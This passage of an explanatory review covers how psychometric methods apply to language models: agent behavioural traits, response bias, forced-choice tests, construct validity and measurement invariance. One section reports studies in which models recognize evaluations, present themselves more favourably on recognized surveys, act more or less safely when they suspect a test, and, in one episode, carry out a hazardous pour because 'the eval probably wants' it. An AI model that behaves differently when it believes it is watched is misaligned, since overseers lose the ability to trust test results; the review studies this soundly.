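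Kishore chose the variances, so these numbers don't estimate how large the effects are in real models. They show that a researcher can get excellent agreement by repeating only the part of the measurement that hardly affects the scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses the same theory to treat prompts, temperatures, models and judges as explicit sources of error.

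Gringras applied the theory to real results from six models on four safety benchmarks, given directly and through three harnesses. For a composite safety score, G was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is so wide that the composite might be useless or quite good, and six models are probably too few to tell which. But some interactions were large. On the sycophancy test, a harness that split each question into parts for separate calls to the model lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

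### Behavioural traits of 80 models

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used these ideas to look for traits in agents' behaviour. Their method, A-B-D, needs no questionnaire. They collected 345,667 trajectories (step-by-step records of agents' runs) from 21 public benchmarks covering 12 kinds of task. They removed unsuitable records and kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task and harness, which left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses to analyse.

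Each trajectory was described with 318 features. For 211 of these, the open model GPT-OSS-120B labelled the behaviour in each of 947,383 steps, using labels such as planning, reasoning and executing. These 211 features record how often each behaviour occurs, when it occurs, and what accompanies or follows it. The other 107 come from software that mostly counts words in categories such as pronouns or expressions of certainty.

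A raw count would confuse the model with its circumstances. If a harness tells agents to write a plan before each step, every model in it will seem fond of planning. For each feature, Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed model:

feature = average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

They subtracted the estimated task and harness effects and kept the rest. The equation also has to include the model effect, which they don't subtract, because otherwise a harness used mostly by one talkative model would appear to cause talkativeness, and subtracting the harness effect would remove the trait. They also dropped harnesses that had run only one model, because model and harness effects can't be separated there.

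Each feature then had to pass three filters:

- **Stability of at least 0.7.** Zhao and colleagues split each model's trajectories on each task into random halves, correlated the averages of the halves and applied the Spearman-Brown formula. A raw correlation of 0.54 is just enough.
- **Cross-task consistency of at least 0.3.** They correlated the models' averages on one kind of task with their averages on another, for every pair of tasks with at least four models in common, and took the mean.
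- **A share of variance between models of at least 0.10.** At least a tenth of the variation had to lie between models and not between trajectories of the same model.

The first filter left 179 features, the second 118 and the third 79. The last two thresholds are lenient. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.3 because correlations across situations rarely exceed it in research on human personality. At that level, a model's behaviour on one kind of task only weakly predicts its behaviour on another. With a share of 0.10, a single trajectory is weak evidence about the model, but the average of 30 independent trajectories has a reliability of 0.77 by the Spearman-Brown formula. The traits are therefore tendencies that appear over many runs, and a user may not notice them in a single run.

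Factor analysis reduced the 79 features to six factors, two for actions and four for language.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does |
|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" |
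| Energetic | Narrates its checking, with phrases such as "let me check" and "Great" |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most planful model and GPT-5.1 the least. Some of the names overstate what the features measure. For example, "Responsible" measures a polite, collaborative style, so an agent could score high on it while deleting the wrong files.

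The two action factors account for 78% of the variance in their features, partly because of how Zhao and colleagues built those features. Several count planning early, midway and late in a run, or planning that follows some other behaviour, so a model that plans a lot will score high on most of them almost automatically.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time, to check that no single kind had produced the factors. They compared the factors using a congruence coefficient, for which 0.95 or more conventionally means that two factors are the same. Both action factors reappeared every time, with coefficients of at least 0.97. The language factors were less stable, and their number varied from three to six. The absolutist factor's coefficient fell to 0.61 without software engineering, and the factor had no counterpart without dialogue.

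This is good evidence that the action factors don't depend on one kind of task. It doesn't show that they would appear in other models, since every repetition used the same 80 models, many from the same few families. Leaving out one family at a time would test that.

The labelling is a more serious weakness. One person labelled 56 steps from eight trajectories, and agreement with GPT-OSS-120B's labels was low, with a kappa of 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The two action factors depend mostly on planning and reasoning. The filters can't detect consistent labelling errors. If GPT-OSS-120B regularly mislabels a phrase as planning, it will do so in both halves of the data and on every task, and the error will look like a stable trait of the models that use that phrase. GPT-OSS-120B is also one of the 80 models measured. Relabelling a sample with a different model would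 show how far the action factors depend on the labeller. The language factors aren't affected because they come from word counts.

The scores also differ between versions of a model. Zhao and colleagues report each score as the number of standard deviations from the average model. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 for planful and 4.33 for responsible, while the October 2024 version scored −0.96 and 1.67. The update may have changed the model's behavior, or the adjustment may not have removed all the effects of the different tasks and harnesses in which the two versions ran. Running both versions on the same tasks in the same harness would distinguish these explanations.

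## Response bias: consistent answers that do not reflect a trait

Items in a questionnaire can correlate because they measure the same trait or because of a response habit. Suppose one model tends to choose high numbers and another low ones, whatever the statement. If every item describes careful behaviour, such as "I ask before deleting files", the first model will look more cautious on all of them. Cronbach's alpha will be high, even though the scores reflect only which numbers each model tends to choose.

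Response bias is a systematic lean towards one end of the scale or one option. Reverse-keyed items expose it. A cautious model should disagree with "I delete files without asking", but a model that favours high numbers will agree with both that statement and statements that describe caution.

Repeating a questionnaire doesn't reveal response bias, because the bias affects the answers in the same way each time. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models with human survey respondents. One model, Scout, gave the same answer to a repeated item about 93% of the time, compared with about 73% for people. Yet Scout's answers to opposing personality items contradicted each other about 21% of the time.

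### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as a sum:

response = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait and b is the response bias. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A strong trait therefore raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed items, while a positive bias raises both. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves a forward mean F and a reverse mean R, taken before any recoding:

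F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items of a caution questionnaire and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. The model is close to neutral on caution but answers one point too high on both kinds of item.

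Using only the forward-keyed items would give a score of 4.2, which looks very cautious. Using only the reverse-keyed items would give 2.2 (3.8 recoded as 6 − 3.8), which looks rather reckless. Eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items would give 3.8, and five of each would give 3.2. The choice of items can therefore largely determine the profile.

The same model shows how much of the difference between test takers comes from bias. If trait and bias are independent, and noise is negligible, F and R each have a variance equal to the trait variance plus the bias variance. Their covariance is the bias variance minus the trait variance, because the trait enters the two means with opposite signs. The correlation between F and R is therefore

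ρ = (V(bias) − V(trait)) / (V(bias) + V(trait))

and rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

bias share = V(bias) / (V(bias) + V(trait)) = (1 + ρ)/2

If test takers differ only in the trait, ρ is −1 and the share is 0. If they differ only in bias, ρ is +1 and the share is 1. Any remaining noise pulls ρ towards zero and the share towards one half, so extreme results look milder than they are.

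It also follows from the model that bias inflates consistency most when reverse-keyed items are rare. After recoding, two items with the same keying have a covariance of V(trait) + V(bias), and two with opposite keying have V(trait) − V(bias). In a long instrument where a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the average covariance is about

V(trait) + (1 − 2p)² · V(bias)

If no items are reverse-keyed, all of the bias variance adds to the apparent agreement between items. That share falls to 64% when 10% of the items are reverse-keyed, 4% when 40% are, and zero when half are.

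### 56 models and 29 instruments

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 open and ten proprietary. The models answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO, which supplies one instrument for each Big Five trait, and a battery of 24 instruments on risk preference, which includes both questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. For comparison, Meyer and colleagues used existing data from 20,993 people who took the personality questionnaire and 1,507 who took the risk battery.

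Among people, mean answers to the forward and reverse items for each of the five personality traits had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82, as expected if people differ mainly in the traits. Among models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Bias therefore accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five of the models gave the same numerical answer to all 300 items. Without them, the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, which still corresponds to a bias share of roughly 78–87%.

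Across all 29 instruments, the average correlation between items fell as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose (correlation of −0.95). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average was 0.61 and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as good evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average was about zero, and alpha was −0.52 for one of the tasks. People's answers also became less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, but the correlation was only −0.41.

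Language models often mishandle negation, which could make reverse-keyed items harder for them to interpret. Meyer and colleagues tested this by dropping the reverse-keyed personality items that contained a negation, and the results barely changed. They also varied whether the prompt included earlier items, whether answers came from generated text or from token probabilities, and whether the options were in the usual order. The relationship between keying and consistency held in all ten conditions, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95.

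The bias share describes differences between models, so it depends on how much the models' traits vary. If training had made all 56 models about equally agreeable, even a small bias could explain most of the remaining differences. The size of the bias therefore matters too. Among open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger models were only slightly less biased, and the relationship between model size and bias was not statistically significant for any trait.

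Proprietary models did better. Their median bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice the human median for openness and extraversion, and fell in between for neuroticism. Across all the instruments with enough items of both kinds, the average bias was 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open ones and 0.09 for "the average human". The last figure understates the bias of individual people because it comes from answers averaged over many of them, and those who say yes too often partly cancel out those who say no too often, so the human median is a fairer comparison.

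The study treats each model as one respondent in its default state, so it doesn't address the personas that Serapio-García and colleagues tested. It also used a temperature of zero for generated answers, which can exaggerate a slight preference. This is unlikely to explain the results for the open models, which were also tested using token probabilities, but the proprietary models were tested only on generated text. Ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions about the systems most people use.

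One lottery task is also flawed because the keying of its items coincides with whether the gamble involves gains or losses. A model that avoids risk when it could gain and takes risks when it could lose would therefore appear biased towards one option. This makes the bias estimate for that task hard to interpret, but it can't explain the overall pattern because there are 28 other instruments.

### Acquiescence, position bias and social desirability

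Acquiescence is the best-known response bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a standard definition, "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content", and cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% in people. Sühr and colleagues tested early chatbots for it by subtracting the mean of the recoded reverse-keyed items from the mean of the forward-keyed items. On a scale from 1 to 5 this difference is F + R − 6, where F and R are the forward and reverse means before recoding, and it is twice the b of Meyer and colleagues. The difference was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

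Later results don't support a general rule that models answer yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that a study by Braun put 37,975 variations of questions to models in English, German and Polish, and found a lean towards "No" in English. The paper's own tests found that some models leaned strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. Meyer and colleagues also found biases in both directions, so they doubt that training models to please users explains the pattern.

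Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place or label, such as always choosing B. People have it too. In an American election survey that *Artificial Societies Benchmark* examines, reversing the options for a question about attention to politics lowered the share of respondents choosing the first category by about 4.4 percentage points. On an ordinary rating scale, position bias can look like acquiescence, because the highest number also means the strongest agreement. Reversing the scale so that 1 means strong agreement separates the two. A model that favours high numbers would then disagree with everything, while an acquiescent model would switch to low numbers.

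Behavioural tasks are also vulnerable to position bias. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that always picks B appears risk-seeking. As with questionnaires, the remedy is to vary the order, making the risky lottery option A in half of the problems. In the wider comparison, average bias was larger for the risk instruments (0.51) than for the personality instruments (0.30).

Social desirability is different because it depends on what the item says. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edwards, who described a tendency to claim desirable statements about oneself and reject undesirable ones. Suppose a model describes itself as calm because calmness is desirable, perhaps because of its training. It rates "I worry about things" low and "I keep my cool" high. If its forward and reverse means for neuroticism are 1.5 and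 4.5, the formulas give a trait of 1.5 and a bias of zero. A calm respondent would produce the same numbers. The method of Meyer and colleagues counts social desirability as part of the trait, so even a bias share of zero would not show that a self-description was accurate.

Psychologists sometimes detect social desirability with flattering statements that are true of almost nobody, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". A person who agrees is probably exaggerating. A chatbot's agreement is harder to interpret, because its developers may have trained it to apologize whenever a user corrects it, and the statement could then be accurate.

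Another approach is to ask indirect questions. Ye and colleagues report that models avoid claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but reveal them in prompts that raise the subject through a situation. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* compares a model's answers about itself with its answers as a simulated person, using a 48-item questionnaire written for language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models least willing to report distress, loss of control or personal flaws endorsed such items at 0.19 as themselves and 0.47 as a simulated person. For the most willing quarter, the figures were 0.54 and 0.58. The paper calls this socially desirable responding "by proxy", because the people who prepared the training data manage the impression.

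Each of this questionnaire's two scales has only four reverse-keyed items out of 24, so by the formula above about 44% of any bias variance would still add to the scales' consistency. This makes their alphas of 0.82 to 0.94 less impressive. But acquiescence has more trouble explaining one of the paper's main findings, that post-training raised scores for warmth and meaning by 0.20 on average and scores for distress and flaws by only 0.04. If post-training had merely made models agree more, both scores should have risen by similar amounts, unless training models to deny distress offset the effect.

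### Answers when a model recognizes a test

Social desirability bias is a bigger problem if models present themselves more favorably when they recognize a test. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) varied how many items from a 100-item Big Five questionnaire models saw at once. When the number rose from one to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable end on every trait, by 0.82 points on average. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02.

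Including more items in a prompt could change answers for other reasons, such as a tendency to be consistent with earlier answers. However, GPT-4's scores also shifted when the prompt contained a single item and identified it as part of a personality survey. Wording all the items in reverse roughly halved the shift, so acquiescence was at most part of the cause. These models date from 2022 to 2024.

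Newer models recognize tests well, at least when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify 413 records of evaluations and 333 of ordinary use. The models' AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In every proprietary family, the newest release did best. Personality questionnaires should be at least as easy to spot, since the models that Han and colleagues tested nearly always matched items to the right traits. GPT-5 could also state the score for each answer option, including those of reverse-keyed items, with an average error of 0.01 points. Reverse keying therefore doesn't protect against a model that aims for a particular profile.

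Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, and a model can do either without changing its answers. Remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning are only partial evidence of whether it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a direction in the internal activations of each of six open models that separated test prompts from real users' prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness that it was a test. The prompts whose activations looked most test-like were hardly more likely to produce remarks about being tested. Some of the difference in activations may reflect the prompts' style rather than recognition of a test. But pushing the activations towards the test end of the direction made models mention evaluation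 more often, which suggests that the direction is related to recognizing tests.

Evidence on how test awareness affects behaviour is mixed. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the activations associated with test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. *SayDo* (November 2026) tested models that control robots. Their written reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes with a hazardous task and 6% of episodes with continuing feedback. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not, and two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

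If suspecting a test makes models act more safely, tests would underestimate unsafe behaviour in real use. But the comparison doesn't prove that suspicion caused the safer choices, because an obviously dangerous request may both arouse suspicion and make a model more careful. Suspicion can also have the opposite effect. In one episode, a model considered that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated evaluation, but decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. *SayDo* concludes that awareness of being tested did not systematically influence outcomes.

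Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on harmful medical or financial advice and measured how far their behaviour changed. Their behaviour changed at least as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, so the models did not seem to be hiding the effect from obvious tests. Kaplan acknowledges that this result doesn't rule out such hiding.

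Whether the model reasoned before answering mattered much more. When one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned first, its answers barely changed until 90% of the medical advice it had trained on was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so Kaplan found no sign that it was concealing bad intentions. A researcher who tested only with reasoning switched on would still have missed most of the change.

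### Balanced items, forced choice and statistical modelling

Balanced keying is the simplest remedy for acquiescence and for a preference for one end of the scale. With equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, the bias cancels out of the average score. Researchers should also report the forward- and reverse-keyed means separately, since a trait score of 3.2 means something different with a bias of 1.0 than with no bias. Good reverse-keyed items take work to write, and they are thought to reduce validity slightly in tests of people.

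Reversing the response scale for every item doesn't help, because the bias still shifts all the item scores in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it for half of the items, which would take much less work than writing new ones, but nobody has tested this yet. It would address a preference for high numbers but not acquiescence in the strict sense, since a model that agrees with everything would choose "agree" at whichever end of the scale it appeared.

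The forced-choice format is meant to reduce socially desirable responding. Instead of rating "I am sociable" and "I am organized" separately, the respondent chooses which describes it better. If the two statements are equally flattering, a tendency to give flattering answers favors neither. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built such a test from 60 Big Five statements. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and an optimization program paired statements about different traits so that the desirability ratings within each pair differed by no more than 0.18.

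Simply counting the choices would make respondents hard to compare. If each of 30 choices gives a point to one trait, every respondent gets 30 points in total, so a high score on one trait forces lower scores on others. A respondent high on all five traits would get the same total as one low on all five. To solve this, Okada and colleagues used an item response model. In this model, each statement has an unobserved appeal that depends on the respondent's traits, and the answer depends on the difference in appeal between the two statements.

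One study gave nine models 50 personas with known trait levels and told them either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress shifted scores significantly in all 45 combinations of model and trait when the models gave ordinary ratings, but in only four when they compared items in matched pairs. Scores from the matched pairs followed the personas' assigned traits less closely, although the correlation usually remained at 0.50 or above. The weaker match may be partly due to collecting 30 comparisons instead of 60 ratings.

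These results show that forced choice reduces the effect of an instruction to fake, although some models' answers still shifted noticeably even with matched pairs. The experiment did not test whether forced choice also corrects the desirable self-description that a model may give by default because of its training. Position bias can also return unless researchers vary which statement in each pair comes first.

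Statistical modelling can separate trait from bias even when forward- and reverse-keyed items are unequal in number, as the formulas for θ and b do, but it needs some items on which trait and bias have opposite effects. With forward-keyed items alone, the only equation is F = θ + b, so a mean of 4.2 fits a trait of 4.2 with no bias as well as it fits a trait of 3.2 with a bias of 1.0. Collecting more responses to forward-keyed items would not show which is correct.

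Kriegmair and Wulff needed no reverse-keyed items in their word-rating study because they treated each model's general tendency to rate high or low as bias. This method works well for showing that models differ in more than their use of the scale. It is less suitable for scoring a trait such as caution, because a cautious model should score high on all the forward-keyed items, and the method would remove that pattern along with the bias.

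## Construct validity: whether a human trait applies to a language model

A score corrected for response bias may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the evidence that a score reflects the construct it is named after. Suppose every statement in a caution questionnaire is about asking for permission. A model could score high because it often asks users for permission, even on trivial matters, and still give reckless medical advice.

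The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that the committee distinguished four types of validation. Predictive and concurrent validation compare scores with an independent measure of an outcome, such as job performance. Content validation checks that the items are a good sample of the subject. Construct validation is for attributes like agreeableness, for which no single outcome or list of tasks can serve as the standard.

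Cronbach and Meehl placed the construct in a nomological network ("nomological" means "lawful", according to Trochim's *The Nomological Network*). The network states how the construct should relate to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. A theory of caution might predict that cautious models ask for confirmation more often before irreversible actions and express less certainty about guesses, but are no better at arithmetic. Each prediction that could have failed but turns out to be correct supports both the theory and the test.

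| Kind of evidence | What would support a model's caution score | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the construct | Items on files, money, medical advice and private data | Items on files only |
| Factor structure | Items correlate in the pattern that the theory predicts | Forward- and reverse-keyed items form separate factors |
| Convergent evidence | Another test of caution ranks the models similarly | The two tests disagree |
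| Discriminant evidence | Scores have little to do with politeness or verbosity | The wordiest models score highest |
| Response process | The model's answer depends on whether an action is reversible | The model picks any option that contains the word "ask" |

Later theorists treated all of this as part of one judgement about what scores mean. That judgement also covers whether the meaning holds across groups and settings, how scores relate to outside outcomes, and what happens when people use the test.

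When a test correlates with others meant to measure the same trait, this convergent evidence supports its validity only if the other tests do measure that trait. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench. Its developers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. But if those benchmarks reflect how much computing power went into pre-training, the correlation suggests that IntelliBench does too.

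### Factor models and their fit

Most evidence about structure comes from the common factor model. In its simplest form, the answer to item i is

X_i = τ_i + λ_i · ξ + ε_i

where ξ (xi) is the respondent's level on the factor. The intercept τ_i is the expected answer when ξ is zero, the loading λ_i is how much the answer changes when ξ rises by one, and ε_i is everything else that affects the answer. If the item and the factor both have a variance of 1, the loading is the correlation between them, and its square is the share of the item's variance that the factor explains. Two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on the same factor should then correlate at 0.48, provided that they have nothing else in common. Researchers can test the model by checking whether the correlations follow this pattern.

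Exploratory factor analysis, which Contreras used for the chatbot questionnaire, lets every item load on every factor. Confirmatory factor analysis starts from a structure that the researcher specifies in advance, usually with each item loading on its own factor and no other. The software looks for the loadings that best reproduce the observed relationships between items, and fit indices describe how close it came:

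- The comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) show how much better the model does than one in which all the items are unrelated. The best value is about 1, and the usual minimum is 0.95.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit while penalizing complicated models. The best value is 0, and the usual maximum is 0.06.
- The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between the observed correlations and those that the model implies, so lower is better.

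Good fit doesn't show that a factor is the intended trait, since response bias alone can make a single factor fit very well.

### Levels of measurement invariance

Comparing models with people requires measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test it in increasingly strict steps.

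Configural invariance means that the same items load on the same factors in people and in language models. It would fail if items about asking permission and double-checking facts loaded on one factor in people but on two unrelated factors in models. A single caution score would then make sense for people but would combine two unrelated tendencies in models.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Suppose the item "I ask before deleting files" has an unstandardized loading of 0.8 in people and 0.2 in models. A two-unit difference in caution would then produce a 1.6-point difference on this item between two people but only a 0.4-point difference between two models, making the models look much more alike than they are.

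Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Suppose the loadings match, but training has taught models to claim that they ask first, which raises the intercept from 3.0 to 3.8. A model as cautious as a person would then score 0.8 points higher on the item. Unequal intercepts could also explain why GPT-5 scores 4.27 on agreeableness, compared with a human average of 3.66. If GPT-5's intercepts on the recoded items were on average 0.61 points higher than those for humans, the gap would appear without any difference in agreeableness.

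A still stricter level requires the unexplained variation in each item to be equal too. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have to show that the structure fits acceptably within each group before testing any of these equalities. Comparing two groups' loadings on a factor makes little sense if one group doesn't have that factor.

Invariance can also fail between models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law can therefore raise a model's average much more than extra training on chemistry, but that gain would not show that law training makes a model more generally intelligent.

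### Human inventories given to models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire item that describes the respondent as inventive. Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%. However, a low loading is unsurprising when all the runs come from one model, and open-mindedness might still be useful for comparing models.

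In their earlier study, Sühr and colleagues created more variation by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer as 100 different personas. They used the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the Big Five Inventory. The table shows results from runs in which each persona answered all the items in one conversation. The human figure for all five traits together comes from a different Big Five questionnaire.

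| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Even the human data fell short of 0.95 throughout, and GPT-4's data fit the simplest statistical model almost as well. Dividing each trait into three narrower facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion, is more realistic and improved the fit for people, but it made the fit much worse for GPT-4. Adding a factor for acquiescence made the human fit acceptable or nearly so, but the software found no solution for any of the language models. In exploratory analyses, the items formed five clean groups, one per trait, in people's answers but not in any language model's.

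Llama 2 had the highest alpha, a measure of reliability, but the worst fit for all five traits together. Someone who looked only at reliability would have concluded that the test worked especially well for it.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, used the HEXACO-60 questionnaire, which adds honesty-humility to a version of the Big Five. They compared 365 people with roughly 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, at temperatures from 0 to 1. The six-factor structure fitted the human data moderately (CFI 0.75, RMSEA 0.07). It produced impossible correlations, above 1, between factors for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the software never reached a solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items identically every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

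An exploratory analysis suggested that response bias was one reason for the failure. In both remaining models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits, which is the pattern such a bias would produce.

Peereboom and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire on dark traits, such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty, which should correlate negatively with honesty-humility. In people the correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. In GPT-3.5 Turbo they were about +0.41, so runs that scored higher on honesty-humility also tended to score higher on dark traits. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as expected, but weaker than in people, at between −0.22 and −0.24. A researcher who looked only at these correlations might have judged the questionnaires valid for GPT-4, even though its answers had no sensible factor structure.

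*Plausible but Not Valid*, an August 2026 audit, covers newer models but tests how well they simulate people. The 37 models received profiles of real Lithuanian employees, with details such as age, education and job role, and answered 68 items on work as those employees might. The results show how well models can stand in for survey respondents, but they are not direct evidence of the models' own traits.

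The audit uses the congruence coefficient to compare factor loadings in the models' answers with those in the employees' answers, where 1 means the same pattern. It also shuffles the item labels 500 times to estimate how high the coefficient would be by chance. Average congruence was similar for work engagement (0.86) and work performance (0.83), but the chance levels were 0.76 and 0.37. All 30 models with a usable solution for work performance did better than chance, compared with 27 of 37 for engagement and 16 of 37 for attitudes to change.

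The models' answers also distinguished related constructs poorly. A standard check compares correlations between the items of two subscales with correlations among the items within each, and a ratio of 0.85 or more suggests that the subscales don't measure distinct constructs. On average, 67% of subscale pairs failed this check in the models' answers, compared with 33% in the employees'. The simulated employees tended to score well or badly on everything, whereas a real employee may be energetic at work without becoming absorbed in it.

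The best model scored 0.81 on overall similarity to the human data, compared with 0.89 for the same employees' real answers. A simple statistical generator scored 0.82 without a language model, using typical correlations learned from other employees. So even the best model resembled the human data no more closely than is possible using the questionnaires' correlations alone.

Together, these studies are strong evidence against assuming that a model's answers will have a human factor structure. They are weaker evidence about whether models differ from one another in human-like traits, because the variation came from runs, personas or employee profiles. Meyer and colleagues did compare 56 models in their default state, but response bias accounted for most of the differences they found. Human tests are also an imperfect standard. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that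 the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown, because few researchers have tested them in the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

### Test items in the training data

Contamination makes validity evidence harder to interpret because a model trained on a test may reproduce the expected pattern of answers without having the trait. Suppose a model has learned which items measure extraversion. When prompted to play a series of characters, it rates those items all high for outgoing characters and all low for shy ones. The items will correlate as the theory predicts, but only because the model learned the theory in training.

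The models that Han and colleagues tested have much of the knowledge needed to answer strategically, though they don't always use it consistently. GPT-4o could state the score for each answer option with an average error of 0.10 points, but it missed by 0.77 when asked to produce a particular score. Qwen3-235B showed the opposite pattern, with an error of 1.06 in stating scores and 0.12 in producing them. A model can therefore answer strategically even if it explains the scoring key badly when a researcher asks.

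Contamination was stronger for the Big Five Inventory and a popular questionnaire on values than for questionnaires on moral foundations and dark traits, probably because the first two are more common online. But contamination can't easily explain the failed factor structures, because a model drawing on Big Five material in its training data should have reproduced the five factors better.

To guard against memorization, researchers can use a test published after the model's training data ends. Peereboom and colleagues' questionnaire on dark traits came out in December 2021, three months after the cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Researchers can also check how well models recall the test items. In the Lithuanian audit, models could reproduce at most 4.7% of the items word for word, and those with better recall did not resemble the employees more closely.

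Researchers can also write new items or have a language model write them, but this may avoid contamination only to cover the trait poorly. A new agreeableness scale might cover only politeness, not trust or forgiveness. Ye and colleagues report that researchers rarely check the content validity of such items.

### Trained and prompted values

Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, so researchers also want evidence about the response process. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models such as o3 matched human accuracy on abstract puzzles but often relied on shortcuts the puzzles' designers had not intended. Their accuracy was therefore a misleading measure of abstract reasoning.

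In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) studied values by examining the internal activations of several open models. Each model answered 26,334 questions from real chatbot users, once without a system prompt and again with a prompt to prioritize one of Schwartz's ten values, such as security or achievement. GPT-4o-mini then classified the answers by whether they expressed the value in question. The researchers computed a direction for each value as the difference in average activations between answers that expressed it and answers that didn't. They did this separately for the unprompted answers, which reflect training, and the prompted ones.

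Adding either the trained or the prompted direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B raised its questionnaire score for the corresponding value. On a six-point scale, the trained direction raised scores by an average of 1.74 points and the prompted one by 2.21. After Han, Lim and colleagues removed what the two directions had in common, the increases were 0.47 and 1.62 points. Trained and prompted expression therefore share part of their mechanism, but prompting also works partly through a mechanism of its own.

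The difference between the prompted and trained directions seems to partly reflect a general tendency to follow instructions. It was similar for all ten values, and adding it also made models better at following unrelated instructions, such as marking gender correctly in a translation. This adds to the doubts about validating a questionnaire with personas, since some of the variation may come from how strongly a model follows instructions.

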